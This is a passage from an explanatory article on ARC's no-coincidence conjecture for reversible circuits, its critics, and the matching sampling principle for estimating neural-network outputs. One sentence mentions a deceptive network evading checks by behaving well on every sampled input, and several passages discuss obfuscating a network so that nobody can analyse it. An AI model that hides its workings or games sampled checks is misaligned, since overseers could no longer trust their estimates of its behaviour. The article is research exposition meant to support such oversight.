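Vaintrob came to think that circuits put the two kinds of reasoning on an equal footing. A circuit might always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 1 only if it finds one. The reason is then a mathematical theorem, although nobody had proved it when Vaintrob wrote. Another circuit might output 1 only if a part that behaves like a random function produces 100 zeros, which has a probability of 2^(−100) for each input, so the reason it outputs 0 is statistical. Listing all the reasons for surprising behaviour in circuits requires a language that can express both kinds. If every surprise has such a reason, finding that language is a well-motivated problem. Vaintrob still thought that ARC should spend less time on universal questions of logic and cryptography and more on particular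 systems.

### Explanations that people may not understand

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks, usually hoping to describe them in terms people can understand. ARC also studies the internals, but it wants explanations that an algorithm can use, for instance to estimate how often a network will fail. It does not think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand all the structures that matter.

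The Alignment Research Center also wants to explain all of a network's performance. Researchers who study only one part of a network can choose a part that suits their methods and make convenient assumptions, such as that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). An explanation of everything the network does cannot rely on assumptions that hold only some of the time.

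Such an explanation could be about as large as the network itself. ARC expects the advice for a circuit to grow roughly in proportion to the circuit, and a language model also contains a vast number of facts about the world, such as that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". This fact can't be deduced from the network's design, but it is part of why the network predicts text so well. ARC's researchers expect an explanation to be a model of the network's activations, and that model would have to learn the same fact.

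A sceptical reader asked ARC whether an explanation could simply be a compressed lookup table of the training data. Under surprise accounting, if the network has learned general rules, an explanation that uses them should have a lower total surprise than the table. If the network has only memorized the data, there may be no better explanation than the table, and ARC would then accept it as good enough.

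## Evidence and objections: does every such circuit have a reason?

Direct evidence for the conjecture is scarce, and all of it comes from small circuits. A reader of ARC's post asked why anyone should expect a short argument for a circuit drawn uniformly at random from all depth-n circuits with P. Neyman answered that ARC had tried this with small circuits and could see why such a circuit had P just by looking at it. He added that the experiments did not settle what happens as circuits get large. He gave no sizes, numbers or methods, and ARC does not seem to have published any.

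Dmitry Vaintrob described similar tests by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Matolcsi sampled many circuits by brute force and, Vaintrob thought, found that simple surprising properties tended to have explanations of the kind ARC expects. Vaintrob was not certain of this, and he gave no sizes or designs either.

### What small circuits can show

We can work out roughly what such an experiment should find. Of the 40,320 gates in ARC's recipe, 3,456 (3 in 35) copy a given input bit, or its negation, to one of their three output wires. Suppose one of the last n input bits passes through such a gate in every layer, is negated an odd number of times in total, and ends on one of the last n wires. Whenever the input ends in n zeros, this bit starts as 0 and finishes as 1, so the output cannot end in n zeros. The circuit therefore has P, and tracing the bit shows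 why.

The table compares the probability of such a traceable bit with the probability that a random permutation has P by luck.

| n | P by luck | Traceable bit, n layers | Traceable bit, n² layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 217 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 55,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 4 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 180 quadrillion |

With n layers, a traceable bit is a more likely cause than luck at n = 3, and almost a thousand times more likely at n = 4. The luck column is only a rough guide here, because such shallow circuits do not mix their inputs well. The reader had asked about circuits of depth n, so Neyman's answer is roughly what one would expect.

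The prediction is different for ARC's own recipe, which has n² layers. At n = 4, a circuit is billions of times likelier to satisfy P by luck than through a traceable bit, so a typical circuit with P might show no structure. Traceable bits become the likelier explanation only at n = 7, where they occur in about 1 in 10^52 circuits, too rarely to find by random sampling.

An unexplained circuit at n = 4 would not count against the conjecture. Up to about n = 16, ARC's distribution contains enough circuits for some to have P by luck, so ARC's principle does not require a reason for every circuit that has P. Testing a single circuit at n = 17 is feasible, since it takes at most 17 billion runs, but it is hard to find a circuit that has P without building in the reason for it.

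Random sampling also finds only the most common reasons. The conjecture covers every circuit with P, and if one in a trillion of these circuits had no short explanation, an experiment that sampled a few thousand would almost certainly miss them.

Finally, results for a finite set of sizes cannot settle a claim about polynomial growth, because a verifier could contain a table of the right answers for every circuit up to some size. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) describes the same problem in research on the lengths of proofs. A lookup table can make all small tautologies (formulas that are true in every case) easy to prove, so a claim that tautologies are hard to prove can apply only to large ones, and it is unclear how large.

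For large circuits, Neyman relies mostly on the chance estimate, which makes P extremely improbable in a circuit without special structure.

### Truths with no reason except that they are true

One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post called the general principle "almost certainly false". Some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time and then break, and some theorems have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter thought it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

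Skewes's number was the example of a pattern that breaks. The logarithmic integral is a formula that estimates the number of primes up to x. It overestimates the true count in every case anyone has computed, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count overtakes it infinitely often. DeDeo also discusses this example and gives e^(e^(e^79)) as the best upper bound on where the count first overtakes the estimate, but that is Stanley Skewes's figure from 1933, and mathematicians have since lowered it to about 10^316.

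The long run of overestimates happens for the same reason as Chebyshev's bias. The formula estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, along with some smaller terms, so it usually exceeds the number of primes alone. DeDeo suggests that the exact crossing point might be a coincidence without a reason, because any particular value was so unlikely in advance. But the first crossing had to happen at some number, and nobody had picked out that one beforehand.

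The long proofs come from Gödel's speed-up theorem. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that some theorems of a formal system have only enormously long proofs in that system, even though a stronger system can prove them in a few lines. Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that the conjecture does not specify a proof system. The commenter still objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own limits, and that a statement just beyond them would look like a coincidence.

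A circuit can express a statement of this kind. Let T be a set of axioms, and let A be a circuit that outputs 1 if its n input bits encode a proof of a contradiction from T. ARC's satisfiability construction turns A into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when no n-bit string encodes such a proof. If T is stronger than the axioms V uses, proving that no such string exists may require an extremely long proof. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* considers a conjecture that the proof needs exponentially many symbols.

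V does not need that proof, because its advice can state T. V then rebuilds the circuit from T and accepts if the result matches. It will also accept circuits built from inconsistent axioms, but these are so rare among random circuits that the mistakes hardly affect its error rate. V can therefore recognize what type of circuit it has been given, even though Gödel's theorem limits what it can prove about P.

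#### Computational irreducibility

The same commenter also appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the quickest way to learn what many systems will do is to run them step by step. On this view, most mathematical truths are arbitrary and can be explained only by checking them. For instance, a simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps, with no explanation shorter than a list of those steps.

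Another participant answered that truths without reasons are common only when they are unsurprising. Anyone who runs enough programs will find some that stop at step 100. Hilton's rule makes this precise by comparing the improbability of a fact with the number of bits needed to specify it. Under this rule, a stopping time of 100 could easily be luck, but P at n = 17 is too improbable to be luck by at least 50,000 bits.

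The commenter accepted this for the digits of π, but not for problems like Collatz's. That problem concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Mathematicians conjecture that repeating this always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. The commenter expected that, among all similar rules, some would behave in surprising ways for no reason.

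Collatz's own rule is a weak example, because a simple estimate predicts the conjecture. After tripling an odd number and adding 1, one can halve the result twice on average, so each round multiplies the number by about 3/4. Sequences should therefore shrink, and a sequence that grew forever would need explaining. For other rules, the objection would need an example whose behaviour is far too unlikely to expect by chance among that many rules, and the commenter did not give one.

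ARC has become less willing to accept facts without reasons. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) argued that some phenomena in a neural network have no real explanation, and that ARC had no clear way to tell them apart from the ones it needed to explain. In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher said ARC had previously expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as unexplained observations. This had worried the researcher because it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" should not be treated the same way.

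The researcher wrote that ARC now believes "in a purely computational system we explain everything". For example, it should be possible to predict, more accurately than by playing out a number of games, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about data from an unknown source, such as which surname usually follows "Barack", still count as brute observations.

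This position allows for some irreducibility. The advice would describe only the network's structure, and an algorithm that reads the advice would compute the many unstructured details. Wolfram's idea would be a problem if those details mattered and computing them took longer than playing the games.

### Theorems with only long proofs

DeDeo's argument starts from a theorem by Uwe Schöning. If NP ≠ coNP, then any proof system has a positive constant ε such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(εm) tautologies of length m have no proof of polynomial length. Later work showed that better axioms cannot eliminate these hard tautologies unless we add a new axiom of similar length for each one. There is probably no efficient way to identify them. DeDeo asks how mathematicians can rely on good reasons when so many truths have no good proof.

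These results guarantee a large number of hard tautologies, but they could still be a tiny share of all formulas. If ε were 1/2, there would be at least 2^50 (about a quadrillion) of them among the 2^100 strings of length 100, which could be as few as one string in a quadrillion.

ARC replies that V does not require a proof. If someone uses ARC's construction to translate a hard tautology into a reversible circuit, the advice can be the formula itself. V repeats the translation, checks that the result matches the given circuit, and accepts without determining whether the formula is true in every case. If NP ≠ coNP, DeDeo's argument does rule out a version of the conjecture in which the advice has to be a proof of P, but ARC does not believe that version either.

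DeDeo suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a possible example of a good reason without an efficient proof. It was still unproved when he wrote in 2024, but mathematicians had a reason to believe it because it has many consequences in apparently unrelated fields. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof that he had found with Claude, so the hypothesis no longer looks like such an example.

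DeDeo also suggests that the no-coincidence principle could seem reliable even if it were false. A mathematician who meets a statement that is true for no good reason will either doubt it, or try to prove it and eventually give up, so counterexamples to the principle would leave little trace. If this is right, mathematicians' experience is weaker evidence for the principle, and so for ARC's conjecture, than it appears.

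### Luck over infinitely many circuits

Some readers doubt the conjecture for the simpler reason that there are infinitely many circuits, so surely one of them has P by luck. One commenter gave this reason for voting that the conjecture is false, and suggested that Goldbach's conjecture might be true by coincidence.

The expected number of circuits in ARC's distribution that have P by luck falls so fast as n grows that the sum over infinitely many sizes is still tiny. The expected number is about 2^(−50,000) at n = 17 and below 2^(−200,000) at n = 18. The total for all sizes from 17 onwards is still about 2^(−50,000), so an exception produced by luck is possible but almost certainly does not exist.

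Goldbach's conjecture is not a coincidence in this sense, because it is what chance predicts. Computers have checked it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. An even number of that size should be the sum of two primes in more than a quadrillion ways, if we presume that the two summands are prime independently of each other. The expected number of exceptions beyond that point is practically zero, so finding one would be an outrageous coincidence.

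A circuit with some structure can still have P partly by luck. Suppose that n = 20 and that four of the first 40 wires are idle. The average number of zero pairs falls from about a million to 65,536, which raises the chance of having none to about 2^(−94,548). That chance is still tiny, but roughly 2^169,000 circuits have four idle wires in those places. About 2^74,000 of them should therefore have P by luck, and they need not be unusual in any other way.

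V must accept all of these based only on the four idle wires. This is safe because only about 1 in 2^17,000 random circuits has idle wires in four given places. But V needs a way to determine how much structure is enough. With only three idle wires, chance falls about 16,000 bits short of explaining P, so a circuit with P would need a further reason.

The calculation assumes that whatever is left after accounting for the structure behaves randomly. That assumption is reasonable for four idle wires, but counting circuits cannot rule out other structure that nobody can describe briefly and that does not behave randomly.

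### Reasons that cryptography hides

Cryptographers know how to disguise a program so that nobody can feasibly work out why it behaves as it does. Dunbar and Aaronson point out in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that such techniques can hide the workings of an AI model in the worst case. Vaintrob raised the same concern about homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data. This concern suggests that a program could have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can check, or even guess, without a secret key.

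Reversible circuits may be particularly easy to disguise. One can add two NOT gates in a row to any wire, since they cancel out, swap neighbouring gates that act on different wires, or replace a few gates with others that do the same thing. Someone could start with the circuit that negates every bit and make such changes at random until the original was unrecognisable, and the result would still have P.

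Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether small random changes of this kind are enough to disguise any circuit. They show that such changes would be enough, given a method for disguising random circuits of limited length and a new assumption about the pseudorandomness of long reversible circuits. This assumption builds on Gowers's conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. ARC relies on a form of the same conjecture to estimate the chance of P, so accepting it makes P look outrageous but also makes it more plausible that someone could hide the reason for P.

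#### Why one process cannot refute the conjecture

A good disguise still does not give a counterexample. Consider any polynomial-time process that takes a string of random bits and always outputs a circuit with P. For any circuit that it produces, the random bits can serve as the advice:

- V runs the process with these bits and accepts if the output is the circuit it was given. It therefore accepts every circuit that the process can produce.
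- All of these circuits have P, and so does at most about one random circuit in 2^n, at least in the model closest to ARC's. V therefore rejects almost all random circuits, whatever the advice.

A secret key protects a disguise only from people without the key. The conjecture requires that suitable advice exists, but nobody has to be able to find it. So the advice can be the key, or the full list of changes that turned the original circuit into the disguised one.

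#### What the argument leaves open

The argument gives each process its own verifier, but the conjecture requires a single verifier for all of them. A partial solution is to let the advice also contain the process, written as a program, and a proof that every circuit the program outputs has P. One verifier could then handle every process that has such a proof and is fast enough to rerun.

V must have a fixed polynomial time limit, such as s^50 for a circuit of size s. It could not rerun a process that takes s^100 steps, even though that process also runs in polynomial time. Whatever limit V has, some polynomial-time processes exceed it, and V would need a quicker way to recognize their circuits.

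Another idea is for V to accept any circuit that the advice can transform, step by step, into a circuit that V already accepts. This fails if V accepts the second circuit for a superficial reason. Suppose V accepts circuits that contain a long, regular pattern of gates. Any circuit, including an ordinary random one, can be given such a pattern by adding gates that cancel out, so V would have to accept every circuit. The method avoids this problem only if V accepts circuits because of what they compute, such as which inputs affect which outputs, rather than how their gates are arranged.

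The hardest cases may be circuits that no efficient process produced. Unsatisfiable formulas are a natural place to look for them. Take a random formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 conditions, each of which involves three variables and rules out one in eight of the possible assignments. The average number of assignments that meet all the conditions is

2^1000 × (7/8)^10,000 ≈ 10^(−279),

so the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove this for typical formulas of this type as the number of variables grows.

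If someone translates the formula into a reversible circuit by ARC's construction, V can accept the circuit with the formula as advice. If that person then disguises the circuit, V can still accept it as long as the advice lists the changes, because V can undo them and check that the circuit never alters its first 2n bits. Almost no random circuit has that property, so V can accept without determining whether the formula is satisfiable.

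But there may be another circuit that computes the same permutation, looks random, and has no short list of changes connecting it to the formula. This is a serious possibility because, by Jordan's theorem, deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation is coNP-complete. So if NP ≠ coNP, some pairs of equivalent circuits have no short certificate of their equivalence. For such a circuit, V would need some other sign that it is unusual.

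Nobody has shown that circuits with P can be this well hidden. Jordan's theorem concerns the worst case, and the pairs that are hard to certify might all have other unusual properties that V could use. Nobody has shown that such properties always exist either, and whether they do is the central disagreement over the conjecture.

### Who believes it

Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He did his PhD in Columbia University's theory group and has discussed the conjecture with a few professors in the field, but he has not described any survey. De Bona, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, also leans towards thinking it is false.

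The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the most specific reason for doubt in *Theory and AI Alignment*, which is based on an October 2025 talk to the UK's AI Security Institute. He discusses a version of the conjecture for neural networks, credits the question to Paul Christiano, who was then at ARC, and says he is sceptical. He suspects that when a network has the unlikely property, the usual cause might be "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". This goes further than the worry about disguises, because it implies that circuits or networks could be inscrutable even if nobody tried to hide anything.

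Aaronson had been helping to make the question precise. He and John Dunbar, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, had just posted their paper on random networks. In it, they call themselves "agnostic" about the neural-network conjecture. In the talk, Aaronson says they have not managed to answer Christiano's question, but he likes that it has an answer.

When Matolcsi left ARC, he was very sceptical that its research agenda would work. Most of his objections concern real networks and data, so they apply more to the agenda than to the conjecture about circuits.

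The conjecture's main supporters are the ARC researchers who proposed it. At least one outside commenter shares their view, but suspects that proving the principle would require more axioms than one would like. Hilton wrote that ARC should look for concrete cases that test its intuitions, so that its researchers either give up those intuitions or have something that will convince others.

As of early December 2026, neither a proof nor a disproof has appeared, and De Bona's conditional result does not settle the question.

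## From reversible circuits to neural networks: the matching sampling principle

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower its loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training data. A trained language model such as GPT-4 has a far lower loss than a network with random parameters. This difference is surprising, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know what in the trained network's structure accounts for it. ARC's interest in surprising circuits comes from this question, but the circuit conjecture does not involve networks or loss.

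### A version for transformers

One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post urged ARC to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants. The commenter also sketched a version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It starts with a computable process that generates random text. The text must have significantly lower entropy than uniformly random text, which means that a good predictor can partly guess what comes next. A transformer has the surprising property if its average loss on this text is low. According to the sketch, there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that reads a transformer and an advice string and meets two conditions:

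- For every transformer with low average loss, the verifier accepts with some advice of polynomial length.
- For 99% of transformers, no advice makes it accept.

Suppose the text uses 256 symbols. A transformer that gives every symbol equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per symbol, and most random transformers do about as badly. If the process generating the text has an entropy of 2 bits per symbol, no predictor can average a loss below 2 bits. We might then call a loss "low" if it is at most 3 bits.

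A verifier that ignored the advice and tested the transformer on 100 fixed texts would correctly reject random transformers, but it could also reject transformers that have the property. Someone could take a transformer with an average loss of 2.5 bits and alter it to predict badly on those 100 texts. They are such a tiny share of all possible texts that the average would hardly change, so the transformer would still have the property but fail the test. ARC's early conjecture about circuits that always output 1 was easier to trivialize, because a single 0 proves that a circuit lacks that property, while a few bad predictions do not prove that the average loss is high.

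A larger test would probably work, though. Random sampling estimates an average loss well, and most complexity theorists believe that a deterministic algorithm can always replace random samples with suitable pseudorandom ones. If they are right, and the process generates text quickly, a verifier could distinguish a loss of 3 bits from a loss of 8 for every transformer without any advice. The transformer version would then be true for an uninteresting reason, since the verifier could confirm that the loss is low without an explanation of why. Property P avoids this problem because zero pairs are too rare for sampling to find, but a principle about average loss has to compare explanations with sampling.

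### Competing with random sampling

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the matching sampling principle (MSP), which concerns a network's average output over all its possible inputs.

Let M be a network's architecture, the layout of its layers and connections, and let θ be its parameters. Together they define a function M_θ that maps n bits to a number. The number could be the network's loss, or 1 when the network does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The input bits are uniformly random, but M can begin with a generator that turns them into, say, pictures of animals, and then classify the pictures.

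The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. Each run is called a forward pass. With 1/ε² forward passes, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For example, ε = 0.01 requires 10,000 forward passes. If the network outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 1/4, so the typical error with 10,000 passes is 0.005.

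ARC's first statement of the principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an advice string π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε above 0:

1. G runs in time O(1/ε² × the time for one forward pass), that is, within a constant multiple of the time sampling takes.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ's output.
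3. G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

Sampling already meets the first two conditions, at least on average, so the third gives the principle its content.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, and a much longer π would slow this down. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than would fit in its own description.

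#### Why a mechanistic estimator might keep up

ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit. A naive calculation suggests that it outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference, whereas a mechanistic estimator would need an explanation for it.

One possible reason is that several gates share inputs, as in the six-gate circuit that Christiano and colleagues used. The advice can then list the correlations that matter. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can run the circuit on every combination and get the exact answer in about a tenth of the time that sampling takes to detect the difference.

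If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can try 512 of the combinations and count each of the others as one half. If the outputs are effectively random, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Understanding the structure helps only a little in cases like this, which is why ARC claims in general only to match sampling.

It predicts much larger gains when a network has a lot of structure. For instance, a network might output 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10^(−18). Direct sampling would take about 10^18 samples.

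Later versions of the principle are stronger. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure if it is also given a record of how the parameters were trained or selected. Their intuition is that deliberately choosing what to check should always work at least as well as checking blindly. They acknowledge that this would have bold consequences. For example, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

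### Keeping the answer out of the advice

ARC points out a flaw in its first statement of the principle. The advice could be the average output, written as a number, and G could copy it.

ARC's solution is to give the network a second input, c, called the context. G now has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over all x for a given c, and its accuracy has to be competitive on average over random contexts:

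E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The limits on time and length stay the same. The advice can depend on θ but not on c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages to estimate, too many for the advice to list, so it has to help with whichever context comes up. In the chess example, c could encode a starting position and x the random choices that the two networks make. The advice would then have to help G estimate the win rate from a position chosen at random.

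ARC requires accuracy for random contexts c rather than for every c, because the network might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Accuracy for every c would then require estimating the average output of any program, however difficult, with no advice about that program.

The new input closes the loophole only partly. If a network's average output is the same in every context, the advice can still contain that number, and only the requirement that G be mechanistic prevents G from copying it.

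#### One estimator for all programs

ARC also considers a special case in which θ is a program that a universal computer runs on (c, x) for up to a million steps. A single estimator for this case would solve the whole problem, because any network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its parameters. The extra length depends only on the architecture.

In another variant, θ is empty and the random context c is the program. G then gets no advice, because nothing is fixed for the advice to describe. As G gets more time, its estimates have to converge on the right answer for every program, since every program has some chance of being drawn. ARC thinks G would probably have to search systematically for structure on its own.

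The tolerance ε is almost unnecessary. A new architecture can run the old one on m random inputs and average the results. It has the same average output and 1/m of the variance, so matching a single sample from it amounts to matching m samples from the original. The full principle follows if one estimator works for every m.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC illustrates the word with an estimator whose advice gives only a crude argument that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling algorithm would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer

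100/2^n,

because it has found the output for 100 inputs and has no structural reason to change its default for the others. With n = 100, that is about 8 × 10^(−29). If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that someone who samples assumes that whatever made one output large is probably present elsewhere too, without identifying it. Mechanistic estimation does not allow this step.

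Michael Winer of ARC describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, "for any object". His 2026 overview gives four examples of forbidden inferences:

- A model's loss is low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- Two neurons in different layers are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- The same two neurons are correlated on 100 samples from a mechanistically calculated model of an earlier layer, so they are correlated in general.
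- Someone derives a very complicated object from the model by mechanistic means and tests it on 100 samples, so its average behaviour matches the sample.

The last two examples exclude methods that analyse part of a network and then sample from the analysis. Winer wants a rule that a deceptive network could not evade by behaving well on every sample. He extends the rule to the network's components and anything built from them.

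The rule allows randomness. Winer illustrates this by scoring each whole number up to 2^30 as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimating the average score. Suppose someone checks a million random numbers and their scores total −1,000. Sampling gives an estimate of −0.001. A mechanistic estimator can use the same million numbers, but it treats each unchecked score as 0 on average, so it divides −1,000 by 2^30 and gives about −0.0000009.

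In this case the mechanistic answer is probably much better. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the total score up to N grows hardly any faster than √N. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, after Winer wrote. For N = 2^30, the square root is 32,768, which suggests an average score of around 0.00003 or less in size. But the same method would do badly if most unchecked scores were +1 for some reason it didn't account for. Winer holds that an argument exists for any such pattern, and that the advice could supply it.

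Data from the outside world are an exception to the rule. Nobody can deduce from a network's structure how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer accepts learning such facts from samples because nature, unlike a network's parameters, has not been optimized to look good to us. The analysis of what the network does with the data must still be mechanistic.

There is no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer warns readers that they will not come away with a complete understanding of the concept. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify most algorithms confidently and see very few borderline cases, but cannot yet give a definition that outsiders could apply. The lack of a definition matters little when ARC presents a particular algorithm, since anyone can inspect it and compare its error with that of sampling. It matters more for the general principle,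 because refuting the principle would require showing that no mechanistic estimator works for some architecture, and nobody can prove that about an undefined class of algorithms.

### Explanations built during training

For the main version of the principle to hold, suitable advice only has to exist. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm has to find the advice.

Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed includes the network's random starting values and the random choices of training data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice π and runs in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator must then be competitive with sampling on average over random contexts and seeds.

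Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training. ARC imagines E adding to the explanation as training adds structure to the network. The main version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can pick the hardest parameters and E the most helpful advice.

Watching the training is important because a finished network's workings may be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. Winer acknowledges that mechanistic analysis of a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated it this way. But if the obfuscation depends on a random key chosen during training, the key is part of the seed, and E can read it. Similarly, the random bits used by a process that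 generates circuits could serve as the advice.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates two bets behind this programme. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found many phenomena and reliably explained them, which gives him some hope that gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, can also find explanations for what it produces. In a reply to a reader, he said that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training.

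### Advice taken on trust

The principle does not require G to check its advice. For "train and explain", ARC argues that checking is unnecessary because E produces the advice and the principle guarantees that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over training runs.

ARC also argues that some useful advice can't be checked quickly. A training algorithm might try many random parameter settings and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this during training and include it in its advice, but it can't supply a short proof, so G has to use the advice without verifying it.

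Trust can make a measurable difference. Suppose θ has 1,000 bits, and each of the 2^1000 choices gives an unrelated random function from 2^30 inputs to 0 or 1. If someone picks the choice whose average output is furthest above one half, that average will be about 0.5006. Sampling with 10 million runs has a typical error of 0.00016, so it would detect the excess. A mechanistic estimator without advice would have checked about 1% of the inputs, and its estimate would still be close to 0.5, an error of nearly 0.0006. If the advice includes how unusual θ is, the estimator can correct for it.

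ARC has considered a version in which G must be able to verify its advice. This version would multiply G's time limit by the length of θ. In the example, the limit would be 10 billion runs instead of 10 million, which is enough to try all 2^30 inputs. For a network with billions of parameters, the extra factor would make the method impractical, which is one reason ARC prefers to trust the advice.

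But trust makes it harder to say what counts as an explanation. ARC wants advice to describe a network's structure and leave out accidental details, except those that result from how someone selected the parameters, as in the example. In those cases the advice comes close to stating the answer, which the random context was meant to prevent.

ARC has outlined an approach that would let G check the advice. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild it and then run it. The plan is to find an estimator that works without advice on every program that is not efficiently compressible. For any other program, the advice would be an efficient compression, and G would check that it rebuilds the original before applying the estimator to the shorter program. The lucky function in the example is a problem for this plan because "the choice with the highest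 average" is a short description of θ, but finding that choice by trying all 2^1000 choices would take far too long.

### How the principle differs from the circuit conjecture

| | Circuit conjecture | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | V must accept every circuit with P and reject 99% of random circuits | All parameters θ in the main version, on average over contexts; "train and explain" also averages over training runs |
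| Checking the advice | No advice may make V accept a typical random circuit | G may trust its advice |
| Finding the advice | It only has to exist | It only has to exist in the main version; "train and explain" requires an algorithm that finds it about as fast as training |
| Result | Accept or reject, for one property | A numerical estimate that improves with more time |
| Formality | Fully formal | Semi-formal, because "mechanistic" has no definition |

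Neither statement is known to imply the other. An estimator can match sampling at counting zero pairs without being able to tell circuits with P from ordinary ones, because sampling is itself very bad at detecting P. When n = 20, about one in a million of the inputs that end in 20 zeros belongs to a zero pair in an ordinary circuit, and none do in a circuit with P. With 10,000 samples, sampling finds no zero pairs about 99% of the time in an ordinary circuit. An estimator that always answered 0 would have an even smaller expected squared error than sampling in an ordinary circuit, and both would be exactly right in a circuit with P.

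The estimator would need about 2^n runs to solve this, which is not polynomial. An estimator that could recognize P in polynomial time might still fail as a verifier because it does not check its advice. False advice could make it accept an ordinary circuit, and V must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives.

The circuit conjecture could be true even if mechanistic estimators cannot match sampling on trained networks. A verifier for P gives only a yes-or-no answer about one property, and its running time could grow as the hundredth power of the circuit's size. The MSP requires numerical estimates for every architecture in about the time that sampling takes.

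The two statements are connected mainly by ARC's reasons for believing them. Winer still treats the no-coincidence principle as part of the programme. If an estimator that works for random networks is wrong about a trained one by many standard deviations, he expects to find a structural reason, which the advice is supposed to describe. A circuit that satisfied P for no structural reason would undermine this expectation but would not refute the MSP.

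## Random neural networks: what has been computed, and a stronger conjecture refuted

In its published work, ARC has matched or beaten sampling mostly on untrained networks. Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Hidden neurons then apply an activation function to that sum, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

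The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which is a standard starting point for training. The inputs are also random and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The problem is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs for one particular set of weights. Averaging over the weights as well would give 0 by symmetry, so a useful estimator has to use the actual weights.

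Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time for a fixed number of layers is of order n²/ε².

### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

Wu and colleagues start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. This method was proposed by Christiano and colleagues in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. Wu and colleagues describe each distribution by its cumulants.

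The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean. The second-order cumulant of X and Y is their covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the variance when X and Y are the same variable. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that their means and covariances do not account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]κ(Y, Z) − E[Y]κ(X, Z) − E[Z]κ(X, Y) − E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

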